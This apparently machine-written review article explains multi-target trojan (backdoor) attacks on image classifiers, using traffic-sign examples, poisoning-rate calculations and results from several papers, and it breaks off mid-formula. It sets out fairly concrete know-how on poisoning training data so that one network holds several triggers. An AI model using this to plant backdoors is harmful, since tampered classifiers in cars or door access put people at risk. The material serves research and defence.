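# Multi-target trojan attacks: several triggers and several wrong labels in one neural network

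## What a multi-target trojan is

A trojan, also called a backdoor, is a hidden rule in a trained machine-learning model. The model works normally on ordinary inputs, but when an input contains a certain pattern, called the trigger, the model gives an output that an attacker chose in advance. Much of the research concerns image classifiers, which assign every picture to one of a fixed list of classes, and most of it assumes one trigger leading to one wrong class. A multi-target trojan is a model with several triggers, each with its own wrong class, called its target class.

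Traffic signs make a convenient example. Suppose a carmaker buys a classifier that recognises road signs in camera images, and suppose somebody tampered with it during training, so that a small sticker on a sign changes the answer:

| Sticker on the sign | Label from the classifier |
|---|---|
| None | The correct one |
| Yellow square | "Speed limit" |
| Triangle | "Yield" |
| Striped patch | "No entry" |

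The classifier labels signs without stickers correctly, so a carmaker who tests it on ordinary photographs will find nothing wrong. But it labels any sign with the triangle sticker "yield", including stop signs and "keep right" signs.

### How altered training images create the rules

A neural network classifier is a function with a great many adjustable numbers, its weights. It takes in the pixels of an image and returns a probability for each class, and the class with the highest probability is its answer. To set the weights, the developer collects a training set of images with correct labels and runs an algorithm that looks for weights $\theta$ that make this sum as small as possible:

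$$\sum_{i} L\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

Here $x_i$ is a training image, $y_i$ is its label and $f_\theta(x_i)$ is the network's output. The loss $L$ grows with the distance between output and label. After training, the developer measures the network's accuracy on a validation set of labelled images that were not used in training.

The attack works because a false label enters the sum in the same way as a true one. Suppose an attacker picks 300 photographs from a training set of 10,000. The attacker pastes a yellow square onto 100 of them and changes their labels to "speed limit", pastes a triangle onto another 100 and changes their labels to "yield", and pastes a striped patch onto the remaining 100 and changes their labels to "no entry". The signs under the yellow squares are of all kinds, so only the square reliably goes with the new label. Weights that respond to the square give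 a smaller sum than weights that ignore it, so the training algorithm moves towards them, and nobody has to program the rule. The 9,700 untouched photographs keep the network behaving normally on signs without a trigger.

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), the paper that introduced this kind of attack, showed that altered training images can make one ordinary network both classify signs and detect stickers. A separate sticker-detecting network that could override the sign classifier would produce the same behaviour, but the user normally fixes the architecture, so an attacker cannot add a second network.

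Trojans differ from adversarial examples, which are small changes to an image that fool an honestly trained network. Wang, Yao and colleagues describe two differences in *Neural Cleanse*. An attacker has to tamper with the model to plant a trojan, but an adversarial example works on an unmodified model. The attacker also computes an adversarial change for one particular image, while a single trojan trigger works on arbitrary images.

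### Attack success rate, clean accuracy and poisoning rate

The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs that receive the intended wrong label. If a tester puts the triangle on 100 stop signs and the classifier labels 92 of them "yield", 5 "speed limit" and 3 "stop", the attack success rate for the triangle is 92%. The 5 speed-limit answers count as failures, even though the classifier mislabeled those signs. The distinction hardly matters with a single target, and Wang and colleagues at one point describe attack success as the percentage of triggered inputs that the model misclassifies. With several targets, that looser definition would hide cases in which the network confuses two triggers. Averaging the rates across triggers can also hide these cases, since rates of 100%, 100% and 70% average 90%.

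Clean accuracy is the share of inputs without a trigger that the classifier labels correctly. It is useful mainly in comparison with the accuracy of a clean network, meaning one of the same design trained on data without poisoned examples. In the traffic-sign experiments of Gu and colleagues, the clean network averaged 90.0% and a network with a yellow-square trojan averaged 89.3%, a gap that few users would notice. The average can hide a larger drop in one class. A network whose trigger was a small picture of a bomb averaged 87.1%, but on genuine speed-limit signs, its target class, it scored 76.3%, compared with 88.3% for the clean network. A user who checked each class separately might have become suspicious.

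The poisoning rate is the share of training examples that the attacker has altered. In the example it is 3% in total and 1% per trigger, so a paper on several triggers that reports only "1%" could mean 1% in total or 1% for each trigger. *Shortcuts Everywhere and Nowhere* (Li, He and colleagues, 2024) puts up to ten triggers into one dataset and defines the rate as the total over all triggers. When it divides a rate of 10% evenly among ten triggers, each gets 1%. Papers also differ in how they insert the altered examples, which changes the total used to calculate the percentage. Gu and colleagues add altered copies to the training set and keep the originals, while *M-to-N Backdoor Paradigm* (Hou, Hua and colleagues, 2022) replaces the originals with the altered images. For a set of 10,000 photographs, adding 1,000 altered copies gives a rate of 9.1% of the enlarged set, while replacing 1,000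 photographs gives a rate of 10%.

### Four arrangements of triggers and targets

Papers on trojans with more than one trigger or more than one target use similar names for four different arrangements.

| Arrangement | In the traffic-sign classifier | What decides the wrong label |
|---|---|---|
| One trigger, one target | Yellow square gives "speed limit" | The presence of the trigger |
| Several triggers, one target (shared-target trojan) | Yellow square, triangle and striped patch all give "speed limit" | The presence of any one trigger |
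| Several triggers, each with its own target (multi-target trojan) | Yellow square gives "speed limit", triangle gives "yield", striped patch gives "no entry" | Which trigger is present |
| One trigger, target depends on the true class (source-dependent trojan) | Yellow square turns "stop" into "yield" and "yield" into "speed limit" | The true class of the sign |

A shared-target trojan gives the attacker backup triggers, but they all produce the same wrong label. Wang and colleagues built one in a classifier of German traffic signs, using small white squares at nine positions in the image. Each square worked as a trigger on its own and succeeded more than 90% of the time, so a defender has to deal with all nine. In another arrangement, called N-to-One, the trojan acts only if several patterns appear together. Those patterns are parts of a single trigger, because removing any one of them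 disables the trojan. A network can also combine shared and separate targets, as in the models Hou and colleagues train, which have up to five target classes and ten triggers for each.

Source-dependent trojans are also called all-to-all or all-to-X trojans. Gu and colleagues made an early one for a network that read handwritten digits. A mark in the corner of the image made the network label each digit as the next one up, with a success rate above 99%.

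Papers use the term "multi-target" for at least three arrangements. Harikumar, Rana and colleagues (2022), in *Defense Against Multi-target Trojan Attacks*, use it for several triggers that each have their own target class, and so does *MTAttack* (2025), which concerns models that describe images in words. *Enhancing All-to-X Backdoor Attacks with Optimized Target Class Mapping* (2025) extends it to a single trigger whose target varies with the true class. Kwon, Yoon and Park (2020), in *Multi-Targeted Backdoor*, train several models, each with only one target, so that one model classifies a triggered image as a stop sign, another classifies the same image as a left-turn sign and another as a U-turn sign.

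Multi-target and source-dependent trojans require the network to learn different things. With a multi-target trojan, the network must tell the triggers apart, but once it has found the triangle it can ignore the rest of the picture. Its typical error is to take a triangle for a square. With a source-dependent trojan, the network has only one trigger to find, but it must still recognise the sign underneath, because the wrong label depends on the right one. Its typical error is to take a stop sign for a yield sign. The high success rate in the digit experiment is therefore no evidence that a network can keep ten triggers apart, because the experiment used only one.

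Some defences look for a pattern that drives many different images into one class. Each trigger in a multi-target trojan does this. For example, the network labels any image with the triangle pasted on it "yield". The trigger in a source-dependent trojan does not, since the triggered images scatter over many classes. A defence that works against one kind of trojan may therefore fail against the other, so testing it on only one is not enough to show that it works on both.

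### Who could plant one, and what several targets add

An attacker who supplies training data needs the least access. Hou and colleagues assume an attacker who can alter the training images and labels but does not know the network's structure, its loss function or the training algorithm. This attacker can still make the carmaker's classifier learn every pairing of sticker and label in the table. Other attacks require more access, such as *Marksman Backdoor* (2022), which optimises its triggers while the model is training and so, as Hou and colleagues point out, requires close control of the training process.

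An outside firm that trains the network for a customer has that control. Gu and colleagues consider a user who sends a trainer a network design and training data, gets the weights back, and accepts them if accuracy on a private validation set reaches an agreed level. The trainer may add images, change the training algorithm's settings, or set weights by hand. The acceptance test offers little protection, since the validation images carry no triggers and the trojan leaves accuracy on them almost unchanged.

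The third possible attacker is a publisher of pretrained models, which users download and adapt to their own task. Wang and colleagues describe an attacker who modifies an existing model and posts it online as an improved version. To test how adaptation affects a trojan, Gu and colleagues took a trojaned network for US signs and retrained its last layers to classify Swedish signs. The adapted network scored 74.9% on clean Swedish signs and 61.6% on signs with the trigger, so the trojan still did damage. But the retrained layers produced a new set of labels, and the trigger now caused a general loss of accuracy instead of leading to a chosen class. The experiment does not show whether a set of several triggers and their targets could survive this kind of retraining.

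It is harder to say how likely these attacks are in practice, but opportunities for them exist. In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the final report of a US intelligence research programme on the subject, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) judge that no single organisation can fully vet the public datasets and third-party models on which AI development now relies. The triggers in one model can also come from different attackers. Li and colleagues consider independent attackers who each alter a different part of the same public dataset. If those attackers have different aims, a model trained on the data will contain a multi-target trojan that nobody designed as a whole.

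An attacker who deliberately designs a multi-target trojan can choose which wrong label to produce after the network has been trained. Hou and colleagues give the example of a company where face recognition controls the office doors and each manager has a separate office. An intruder who wants documents from several offices has to pass for several managers. A trojan with one trigger and one target would open only one door for him. So would a source-dependent trojan, because his face always belongs to the same true class and therefore leads to the same target. With a multi-target trojan, he can wear a different trigger at each door. Likewise, the attacker of the traffic-sign classifier need not decide during training whether to make a car drive through a stop sign or halt on an open road. He can decide at the roadside, where he has three stickers to choose from. However, each extra rule requires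 its own altered training images and gives the network one more pattern to distinguish from the others.

### Where the idea came from

BadNets tested three triggers on photographs of US traffic signs, each in separate networks. The triggers were a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower, all roughly the size of a Post-it note. Gu and colleagues trained six networks, two for each trigger. In one network of each pair, the trigger caused a stop sign to be labelled as a speed-limit sign, and in the other it caused any sign to be given a random wrong label. The stop-sign attack succeeded on 90.3% of images with the square, 94.2% with the bomb and 93.7% with the flower. Gu and colleagues also stuck a real yellow Post-it on a stop sign near their office, and the network labelled a photograph of the sign as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. These experiments showed that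 the attack works with triggers that look different, but they did not test whether one network can hold several triggers.

By 2019, researchers working on defences had put triggers with different targets into the same network to give their own methods a harder test. Wang and colleagues trained models with several triggers in mutually exclusive colour patterns, each leading to its own label. *STRIP* (2019), which proposed a filter for triggered inputs, put ten triggers shaped like the digits zero to nine into one classifier for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. Each digit led to a different class and worked every time. Accuracy on clean images was 87.17%, about one percentage point below that of a network without a trojan.

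Xue, He, Wang and Liu then turned this arrangement into a dedicated attack, One-to-N (2020). All its triggers occupy the same small square in the bottom right corner of the image and differ only in how strongly they change the pixels. In the traffic-sign example, this would mean one sticker in several shades, with a separate target for each shade. Hou and colleagues rebuilt the attack with four targets and measured success rates of 99.61% on handwritten digits, 87.35% on CIFAR-10 and 76.34% on German traffic signs. They attribute the weaker results to the simplicity of the triggers. They may well be right, but they were comparing One-to-N with their own attack and did not have the original code, so their settings could account for some of the shortfall.

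Other early designs also varied one property of a pattern. In *TargetNet Backdoor* (2020), the trigger's location selects the target class, with 100% success on two sets of simple greyscale images, one of handwritten digits and one of clothing. *Imperceptible and Multi-channel Backdoor Attack against Deep Neural Networks* (2022) puts triggers in different colour channels of the image, and each channel's trigger sets off a different trojan.

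## How one network learns several trigger rules

An attacker who wants several rules in one network does not need a special kind of training. The sum that the developer minimises splits into one part for the ordinary images and one part for each trigger. Let $T_k(x)$ be image $x$ with trigger $k$ added, and let $t_k$ be the target class of that trigger. Let $D_0$ be the untouched examples and $D_k$ the images to which the attacker adds trigger $k$. With $K$ triggers, the training sum becomes

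$$\sum_{(x,y)\in D_0} L\big(f_\theta(x),\,y\big)\;+\;\sum_{k=1}^{K}\;\sum_{x\in D_k} L\big(f_\theta(T_k(x)),\,t_k\big)$$

In the traffic-sign example, $K$ is 3. The clean part covers the 9,700 unaltered photographs, and each trigger term covers 100 altered ones. The training algorithm uses only the total, not the separate terms.

An attacker who only supplies data can give a trigger more weight in the training loss by altering more images for it. An attacker who runs the training can instead multiply the trigger loss by a factor, as *Marksman Backdoor* does to balance attack success against clean accuracy.

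### Why one set of weights can satisfy every term

The terms don't conflict, because no input has to receive two different labels. A plain stop sign, a stop sign with a triangle and a stop sign with a yellow square are three different inputs, each with one label, so the network only has to distinguish them.

A small calculation shows how a network can learn a trigger rule. Ignoring the other classes, suppose the network gives a stop sign a score of 9 for "stop" and 1 for "yield". Classifiers usually turn scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by the total, so "yield" gets a probability of $e^1/(e^9+e^1)$, or about 0.03%. The attacker then pastes a triangle on the sign and changes the label to "yield". If the triangle doesn't affect the scores, the loss on this image, which is the negative logarithm of the probability of "yield", is about 8. Suppose instead that a few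 units come to respond to triangles, and their response adds 15 to the score for "yield". The scores are then 16 for "yield" and 9 for "stop", so the probability of "yield" is 99.9% and the loss falls to about 0.001.

On signs without a triangle, those units stay at zero, so the clean part of the sum does not rise. Other units can do the same for the yellow square and "speed limit", and others for the stripes and "no entry". A real network may not keep these units separate. The calculation shows only that one term can be small without another being large, provided that each group of units responds only to its own pattern.

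Trigger rules are also easier to learn than the classifier's main task. A trigger predicts its label by itself and looks much the same each time, while cats vary in colour and pose. Harikumar and colleagues' 2022 attack gave seven of the ten CIFAR-10 classes their own trigger patches. When they repeated the training with only 20% of the data, the triggers still succeeded 99.94% of the time, but accuracy on clean images fell by 10 percentage points.

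### The shortcut picture

Harikumar and colleagues describe the mechanism geometrically. Each image is a point in a space that the network divides into regions, one for each class. In a clean network, changing the right pixels can move a photograph of a stop sign into the "yield" region, but every photograph starts from a different point and so needs its own change. Training on a trigger adds what they call a shortcut subspace, which belongs to the target class and which they draw as a plane above the ordinary images. The trigger lifts an image onto this plane wherever the image started, so the same change works for nearly all images. Some images lie so close to the target region that the direct route is shorter than the route over the plane, so the smallest change that alters their label still depends on the image.

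Their drawing shows a single target, but it can be extended to several in two ways. In the first, the triggers share one vertical axis and differ in height, so that a small lift leads to one class and a larger lift to another. The One-to-N attack resembles this because its triggers differ in strength, and the network has to distinguish those strengths accurately. In the second, each trigger has its own axis, and the network only has to detect which axis the image has moved along. Early attacks had few strengths or axes to choose from. *Marksman Backdoor* puts the limit at four targets for One-to-N and three for the attack that uses colour channels, because an image has only three.

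Patches with arbitrary colours remove that limit. A 4×4 colour patch has 16 pixels with three colour values each, or 48 numbers in all. Even if each number could only be on or off, there would be about 280 trillion different patches, and two patches picked at random would differ in 24 of the 48 places on average. In practice, an attacker is limited by how many examples each pattern needs and how many patterns the network can hold.

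The shortcut picture is an intuition that nobody derived from measurements of the network's internal space, but one experiment fits it well. Harikumar and colleagues showed images with their patches to a clean CIFAR-10 network, which classified 94.54% of them correctly, against 94.55% without patches. The patches alone have almost no effect, so the shortcuts must come from the training.

The evidence is weaker on whether the shortcuts stay separate. *Defense Against Multi-Target Backdoor Attacks*, a later, anonymous manuscript of the same work, suggests that a shortcut to one class also serves classes that look similar. On German traffic signs, a detector flagged the 20 km/h limit as a target although it had no trigger, while other speed limits, such as 30 and 50 km/h, did. It also flagged "keep left" and "keep right", which had no triggers but resemble several arrow signs that did. However,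 the detector flagged 42 of the 43 classes, including all 13 that had no trigger, and the manuscript explains only six of those 13 by similarity. The detector may have been too sensitive.

### Up to 384 targets in one network

In the attack of Harikumar and colleagues, every target class has its own square patch. The patch $\Delta$ has side length $s$, and its corner lies at position $(i^*, j^*)$ in the image. The altered image $x'$ is

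$$x'(i,j)=\begin{cases}(1-\alpha)\,x(i,j)+\alpha\,\Delta(i-i^*,\,j-j^*) & \text{inside the patch}\\[2pt] x(i,j) & \text{elsewhere}\end{cases}$$

The weight $\alpha$ controls the patch's transparency and may differ from one pixel of the patch to the next. If an image pixel has the value 200 and the patch pixel over it has the value 40, a weight of 0.25 gives 160, and a weight of 1 gives 40. All the networks in the main experiments had opaque patches, with a weight of 1.

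The patch may go anywhere it fits inside the image. On a 32×32 image, that allows 841 positions for a 4×4 patch and 625 for an 8×8 patch. Free placement need not make the rule much harder to learn, because convolutional networks, the kind used here, apply the same small filters at every position. A filter that responds to a pattern in one corner will also respond to it in the middle. Free placement also suits an attacker with a real sticker, who cannot count on covering the same pixels every time.

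Each patch had random colours, which made the test harder for the attack than using patches designed to be as distinct as possible. The randomness also prevented the team's detector from relying on regular structure in the triggers.

For each of four datasets, the team trained one clean network and two trojaned networks, one with 4×4 patches and one with 8×8 patches. All figures in the table are percentages.

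| Dataset | Classes with a trigger | Clean accuracy, no trojan | Clean accuracy, 4×4 | Clean accuracy, 8×8 | Attack success, 4×4 | Attack success, 8×8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 7 of 10 | 99.53 | 98.83 | 99.24 | 99.76 | 99.98 |
| CIFAR-10 | 7 of 10 | 94.55 | 93.93 | 94.39 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| GTSRB (German traffic signs) | 30 of 43 | 98.85 | 98.84 | 98.76 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
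| YouTube Faces | 384 of 1,283 | 99.70 | 99.55 | 99.34 | 96.73 | 99.79 |

The 2022 version lists the trojaned network's clean accuracy for traffic signs with 8×8 patches as 100.0, which would be higher than the clean network's. The table uses 98.76, from the later manuscript.

The largest loss of clean accuracy is 0.70 points, on handwritten digits with the small patches. The digit network has only four layers, so even a very small classifier can learn seven trigger rules. Each setting has only one network, so differences of a few tenths of a point could be due to chance. But nothing in the table suggests that a classifier has trouble learning seven or thirty rules.

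Only the 4×4 patches on faces, at 96.73%, have an attack success rate noticeably below 100%. This is an average over 384 triggers, so about a dozen of them might never work while the rest always do.

There may be a limit to how many triggers one network can learn. Harikumar and colleagues used triggers for 70% of the classes in the other datasets, which on YouTube Faces would have meant about 900 targets. They found it hard to keep clean accuracy high with that many and settled for 30%. They give no figures for the 70% setting, so it is unclear whether the network had reached its capacity or the training settings were unsuitable.

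### Moving the patch or the picture

A trigger may not appear in the same position in use as it did in training. The software that crops a traffic sign from a camera image may crop slightly too high, or somebody may stick the patch partly over the edge of the sign. To simulate this, Harikumar and colleagues shifted whole images up or down by a few rows and filled the gap with white pixels. They then shifted only the trigger.

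The comparison included three trojaned CIFAR-10 networks. The first had the seven 8×8 patches as triggers. The second had a single trigger, a BadNets-style checkerboard always placed in the top right corner. The third had an input-aware trojan, which computes a separate change for every image.

When the images moved up, the checkerboard's success fell far more than that of the other attacks, because part of it left the frame. The input-aware trojan's success barely fell, and the seven patches lost a little. When the images moved down, the checkerboard stayed inside the frame and kept working, but the input-aware trojan lost much more success than the seven patches. Shifting only the trigger had similar effects. The checkerboard failed almost completely when shifted up, the input-aware trojan's success dropped sharply when shifted down, and the seven patches kept working in both tests.

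The seven patches were thus the only triggers without a bad case, probably more because of their free placement than their number. A patch that may appear anywhere is still in a permitted position after a shift of a few rows, unless it was at the edge. A single patch with free placement might have done equally well, but the comparison did not include one. All the shifts were digital, and the team acknowledges that physical disturbances could make the attack less reliable.

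### Dividing the altered images among the targets

The more targets an attacker wants, the fewer altered images each one gets. If the training set has $N$ examples and the attacker alters a share $p$ of them, an even split among $K$ triggers gives each trigger

$$n=\frac{pN}{K}$$

images. Li and colleagues use this even split. For a training set of 50,000 images, the size of CIFAR-10, and a total rate of 10%, the formula gives:

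| Targets | Altered images per trigger | Rate per trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,000 | 10% |
| 7 | 714 | 1.4% |
| 10 | 500 | 1% |
| 43 | 116 | 0.23% |
| 200 | 25 | 0.05% |
| 384 | 13 | 0.03% |

The attacker could keep each trigger's rate at 1% instead, but then 43 targets would take up 43% of the training set, and more than 100 targets would be impossible. With many targets, the network has to learn each trigger from few examples.

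The attack of Harikumar and colleagues needed very few altered images. The training algorithm processes examples in small groups called batches, and they fixed the share of altered images in each batch at 10% for digits and CIFAR-10, 2% for traffic signs and 0.2% for faces. If the altered images were split evenly among the triggers, each trigger appeared in 1.4% of training images for CIFAR-10, 0.07% for traffic signs and about one in 192,000 for faces. Each batch of faces held 128 images, so only about one batch in four would have contained an altered image. Success rates of 97% and above from so few examples are surprising, and confirming them would require a count of the altered images per trigger.

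### The trade-off in *Marksman Backdoor*

Other experiments from 2022 suggest the opposite. *Marksman Backdoor* argues that separate patterns for every class must damage the network more than a single pattern does, and that both attack success and clean accuracy will fall as the number of targets grows. The paper tests this by extending three existing kinds of trigger so that every class in the dataset has its own. The triggers are patches, pictures overlaid like reflections in glass, and slight distortions of the image.

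The test covered every wrong class for every test image. Each table cell gives clean accuracy, then attack success, in per cent. Tiny ImageNet is a set of small photographs in 200 classes.

| Dataset and number of targets | Patch, 50% poisoned | Patch, 10% | Reflection, 50% | Reflection, 10% | Warping, 50% | Warping, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 10 | 96.7 / 99.6 | 97.5 / 29.8 | 94.2 / 89.3 | 97.7 / 34.1 | 97.0 / 90.9 | 96.9 / 78.4 |
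| CIFAR-10, 10 | 88.2 / 99.0 | 93.3 / 48.7 | 91.0 / 98.4 | 93.4 / 73.0 | 92.0 / 99.9 | 89.4 / 30.8 |
| GTSRB, 43 | 94.3 / 99.3 | 95.8 / 37.6 | 90.9 / 97.7 | 95.1 / 80.2 | 96.2 / 99.9 | 95.3 / 1.2 |
| Tiny ImageNet, 200 | 52.7 / 95.1 | 57.7 / 0.3 | 42.9 / 84.3 | 57.5 / 13.7 | 54.8 / 99.9 | 56.2 / 37.6 |

For patches and reflections, poisoning more of the data makes the triggers more reliable but lowers clean accuracy. When half of the data is poisoned, the triggers mostly work, but the CIFAR-10 network with patches loses 5.8 points of clean accuracy. Poisoning only 10% reduces that loss to 0.7 points, but the patches then fail more than half the time. On Tiny ImageNet at 10%, patches succeed on 0.3% of images, no better than the 0.5% expected from random guessing among 200 classes. Warping follows this pattern less consistently, and on CIFAR-10 both its trigger success and its clean accuracy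 are worse at the lower rate.

The averages also hide large differences between targets. With reflections on handwritten digits at 10%, the attack succeeded 95.4% of the time for one class and 0.6% of the time for another.

In these results, the network failed to learn 200 rules from 0.05% of the data each. The same type of network can hold that many rules, since the patches on Tiny ImageNet reached 95.1% once half the data was poisoned.

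The shortage of examples is only part of the explanation. On CIFAR-10, at a 10% poisoning rate, the patches in *Marksman Backdoor* succeeded 48.7% of the time and those of Harikumar and colleagues succeeded 100% of the time. Harikumar's attack had seven targets instead of ten, but this raises the rate per trigger only from 1% to 1.4%, which can hardly explain a gap of 51 points. The contrast is stronger on traffic signs, where Harikumar's patches reached 100% with 0.07% of the data for each trigger, while those in *Marksman Backdoor* reached 37.6% with 0.23%.

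Both teams used the same type of network for these two datasets, so the cause is probably the patches or the training settings. The patches in *Marksman Backdoor* also served as a baseline for a competing method, and researchers have little reason to optimize a baseline. The trade-off is real for those triggers in that set-up, but it is poor evidence for a general limit on how many patches a network can learn.

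### Triggers that train together with the classifier

The competing method replaces fixed patterns with a second network, the trigger generator, which takes an image and a chosen target class and computes a faint change across the whole image. *Marksman Backdoor* trains the generator and the classifier together, so the triggers adapt to what the classifier can distinguish while the classifier learns to assign the chosen class to images that carry them. At a poisoning rate of 10%, attack success was at least 99.7% on all four datasets, including Tiny ImageNet with all 200 classes as targets. Clean accuracy fell by no more than one percentage point.

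An attacker may need to control training only once, to prepare the generator on their own computer, and could then attack a developer by supplying data alone. In a further experiment, the team froze a finished generator and used it to poison the data for new classifiers, some with the same design as the original classifier and some with a different one. They trained these classifiers from scratch, and attack success stayed at 99.1% or higher in all eight combinations of design and dataset.

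*Marksman Backdoor* conjectures that this works because training the generator may be close to computing adversarial examples, which often fool networks other than the one they were made for. If so, some of the generator's changes might push even a clean network towards the chosen class, and the success rate would then reflect both the planted rule and a weakness that clean networks share. Showing the triggered images to a clean network, as Harikumar and colleagues did with their patches, would separate the two effects.

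### Seven kinds of trigger in one model

The experiments so far divide one attacker's altered images among triggers of one kind. In *Protecting Against Simultaneous Data Poisoning Attacks*, Alex, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) combined quite different triggers in the same dataset, as might happen if several attackers poisoned it independently. Each trigger kept the poisoning rate it would have had alone. On CIFAR-10, the lowest rate for a single trigger was 0.05%, or 25 images, and the seven triggers together altered about 8% of the data.

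The table shows each trigger's attack success, in per cent, when it is the only trigger in the dataset and when all the triggers are present. The traffic-sign test did not include the optimised pattern.

| Trigger | CIFAR-10, alone | CIFAR-10, together | GTSRB, alone | GTSRB, together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-pixel checkerboard | 92.93 | 91.58 | 90.37 | 93.22 |
| Single pixel | 67.12 | 34.97 | 1.00 | 93.11 |
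| Faint random noise | 99.99 | 99.27 | 98.50 | 99.74 |
| Faint dimple pattern | 99.88 | 96.74 | 99.96 | 100.00 |
| Faint stripes | 18.90 | 45.36 | 56.95 | 49.36 |
| Optimised pattern | 75.60 | 99.93 | – | – |
| Change in image frequencies | 99.97 | 99.98 | 99.67 | 100.00 |

The triggers that worked well alone also worked well when one network learned all seven. That network's clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 91.76%, against an average of 91.89% for networks with one trigger each. Excluding one single-trigger network that did unusually badly raises the average to 92.61%, which is still less than one point above the seven-trigger network. The team doubled the strength of the noise, dimple and stripe patterns at test time, so the success rates for those triggers apply to a more visible pattern than the one in the training data.

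Weak triggers behaved less predictably. The single-pixel trigger lost about half its success rate on CIFAR-10 but went from useless to 93% on traffic signs. Alex and colleagues point out that Schneider, Lukas and Kerschbaum had already observed triggers strengthening one another in *Universal Backdoor Attacks* (2024). Some of the changes may also be ordinary variation between training runs.

Not all of these networks contain a pure multi-target trojan, in which every trigger has a different target. Alex and colleagues drew each trigger's target at random and allowed repeats. With seven triggers and ten classes, the chance that all the targets differ is only about 6%, so the CIFAR-10 network almost certainly had a mix of shared and separate targets. With six triggers and 43 traffic signs, the chance is about 69%.

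The ImageNet test largely avoids the problem, because five targets drawn from 1,000 classes will all differ 99% of the time. It also altered the smallest share of images of any test, with the five triggers together appearing on 0.28% of about 1.2 million photographs. Four of the triggers succeeded 91% to 99% of the time, including the dimple pattern, which appeared on roughly 240 images. The faint stripes appeared on roughly 120 and succeeded 68.1% of the time. They were also at a disadvantage because they were added only to images that already belonged to the target class and kept their correct labels, so the network could classify those images without using the stripes.

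## How colour, shape, texture and coverage affect success

The seven triggers in Alex and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network differed widely in success. Differences in their poisoning rates may explain some of this, but the trigger's pattern also matters. A good trigger is easy for the network to detect and survives any changes to the image before the network processes it. In a multi-target trojan, it must also look different from the other triggers. Most controlled experiments put only one trigger in each network, so they measure the first two properties but not the third.

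### What augmentation does to a trigger

Developers usually augment their training images. The training algorithm randomly crops, flips, rotates or recolours an image before each use, so that the network doesn't learn to depend on details such as the exact framing. An attacker who only supplies data has to add the trigger before this happens, so the augmentation alters the trigger too.

Xue and Lou (2022), in *ESTAS*, explain that augmentation may cut off part of the trigger or change its colour, so the network learns a distorted version. When the network is in use, images are usually only resized, so the trigger arrives intact. Their attack adds the trigger after augmentation rather than before, and they report a higher success rate as a result. It targets encoders, which are networks that learn to summarise images without labels, and it requires the attacker to control the training.

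Experiments use different amounts of augmentation, which makes their results hard to compare. Koffas (2021), in *Backdoor Attacks in Neural Networks*, left shifts and rotations out of training because they distorted the trigger so much. The thesis's success rates may therefore be higher than an attacker would get against a developer who uses shifts and rotations.

### Colour

Each filter in the first layer of a convolutional network covers all the colour channels of an image, so it can respond to colour as directly as to brightness. For example, a filter with positive weights for red and negative weights for green responds to a red patch but hardly at all to a yellow one, which is bright in both channels. An attacker could therefore use same-sized squares of different colours as separate triggers.

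Triggers distinguished by colour work only as long as the colours stay distinct. The standard conversion to greyscale multiplies red by about 0.30, green by 0.59 and blue by 0.11, so a bright red patch and a green patch half as bright come out almost the same grey. Changing the hue of an image mixes the channels, which is a particular problem for attacks that give each colour channel its own trigger, because a change made only in red may end up partly in green and blue.

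A coloured patch may be easier for a network to learn than a grey one. Koffas, Tajalli and colleagues (2023), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Backdoor Attacks in Various Domains*, put squares of random pixel values on CIFAR-10 photographs and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of greyscale pictures of clothing. In one version, they added the trigger only to images of the target class and left the labels correct. This worked much better on the colour photographs, and they think the main reason is that a colour patch has three channels of information instead of one. But the two datasets also differ in other ways. The clean networks were more accurate on clothing, at about 94% against 85% to 90% on the photographs, so networks trained on clothing may have relied less on the trigger to recognise the target class. The team suggests a similar explanation for the clothing results.

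A colour trigger can also cover the whole image. Jiang, Li and colleagues, in *Color Backdoor*, add the same three numbers to every pixel:

$$p_i' = p_i + t = (p_{i,1}+t_1,\; p_{i,2}+t_2,\; p_{i,3}+t_3)$$

Here $p_i$ is a pixel with three colour components and $t$ is the trigger. With $t = (10, −5, 0)$, a pixel with the values (120, 80, 60) becomes (130, 75, 60). The change looks like a slight difference in lighting.

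A large shift looks unnatural and a small one is hard to learn, so Jiang and colleagues search for a compromise. They start with many random shifts, train a substitute network briefly on each and measure its loss on the poisoned images. They then adjust each shift towards its own best version so far and towards the best version of any shift. They penalise shifts that change the images too much, according to three measures of visual similarity. With 5% of the training data poisoned, the shift from this search succeeded on 97.6% of CIFAR-10 images and 96.3% of images from CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. Randomly chosen shifts succeeded on 92.0% and 83.5%.

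The next table shows how the result depends on the poisoning rate. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then attack success, in per cent.

| Dataset | No poisoning | 3% | 5% | 8% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90.05 / – | 89.93 / 93.77 | 89.77 / 97.55 | 89.45 / 98.45 | 87.61 / 99.03 |
| CIFAR-100 | 66.86 / – | 66.45 / 93.25 | 65.86 / 96.27 | 65.77 / 98.51 | 64.03 / 98.84 |
| GTSRB | 93.33 / – | 93.21 / 95.04 | 93.36 / 99.70 | 91.55 / 99.43 | 87.60 / 99.89 |
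| ImageNet | 71.67 / – | 70.28 / 96.44 | 69.11 / 98.16 | 68.75 / 99.01 | 66.53 / 99.17 |

Success is already high when 3% of the data is poisoned. At 10%, clean accuracy is 2.4 to 5.7 points below that of a clean network, perhaps because ordinary photographs also vary in colour and the network responds to some of them as if they were triggered. This loss of accuracy could be a problem for an attacker with several targets, because four colour shifts at 3% each would poison 12% of the data, more than the highest rate in the table.

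Jiang and colleagues tested only one target per network. Several targets would need several colour shifts within a small range, since a shift consists of only three numbers and each must stay small for the image to look natural. A colour patch offers far more room for variation. Random recolouring leaves even less room for distinct shifts. When Jiang and colleagues varied hue and saturation by up to 30% during training, success fell from 97.6% to 91.1% on CIFAR-10 and from 96.3% to 88.3% on CIFAR-100. They explain that the shifted images still differ clearly in colour from the originals after this treatment, but with several shifts, the triggered images would also have to differ clearly from each other.

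### Shape

The outline of a patch affects how many filter outputs it changes. A 3×3 filter overlaps a patch of height $h$ and width $w$ at

$$(h+2)(w+2)$$

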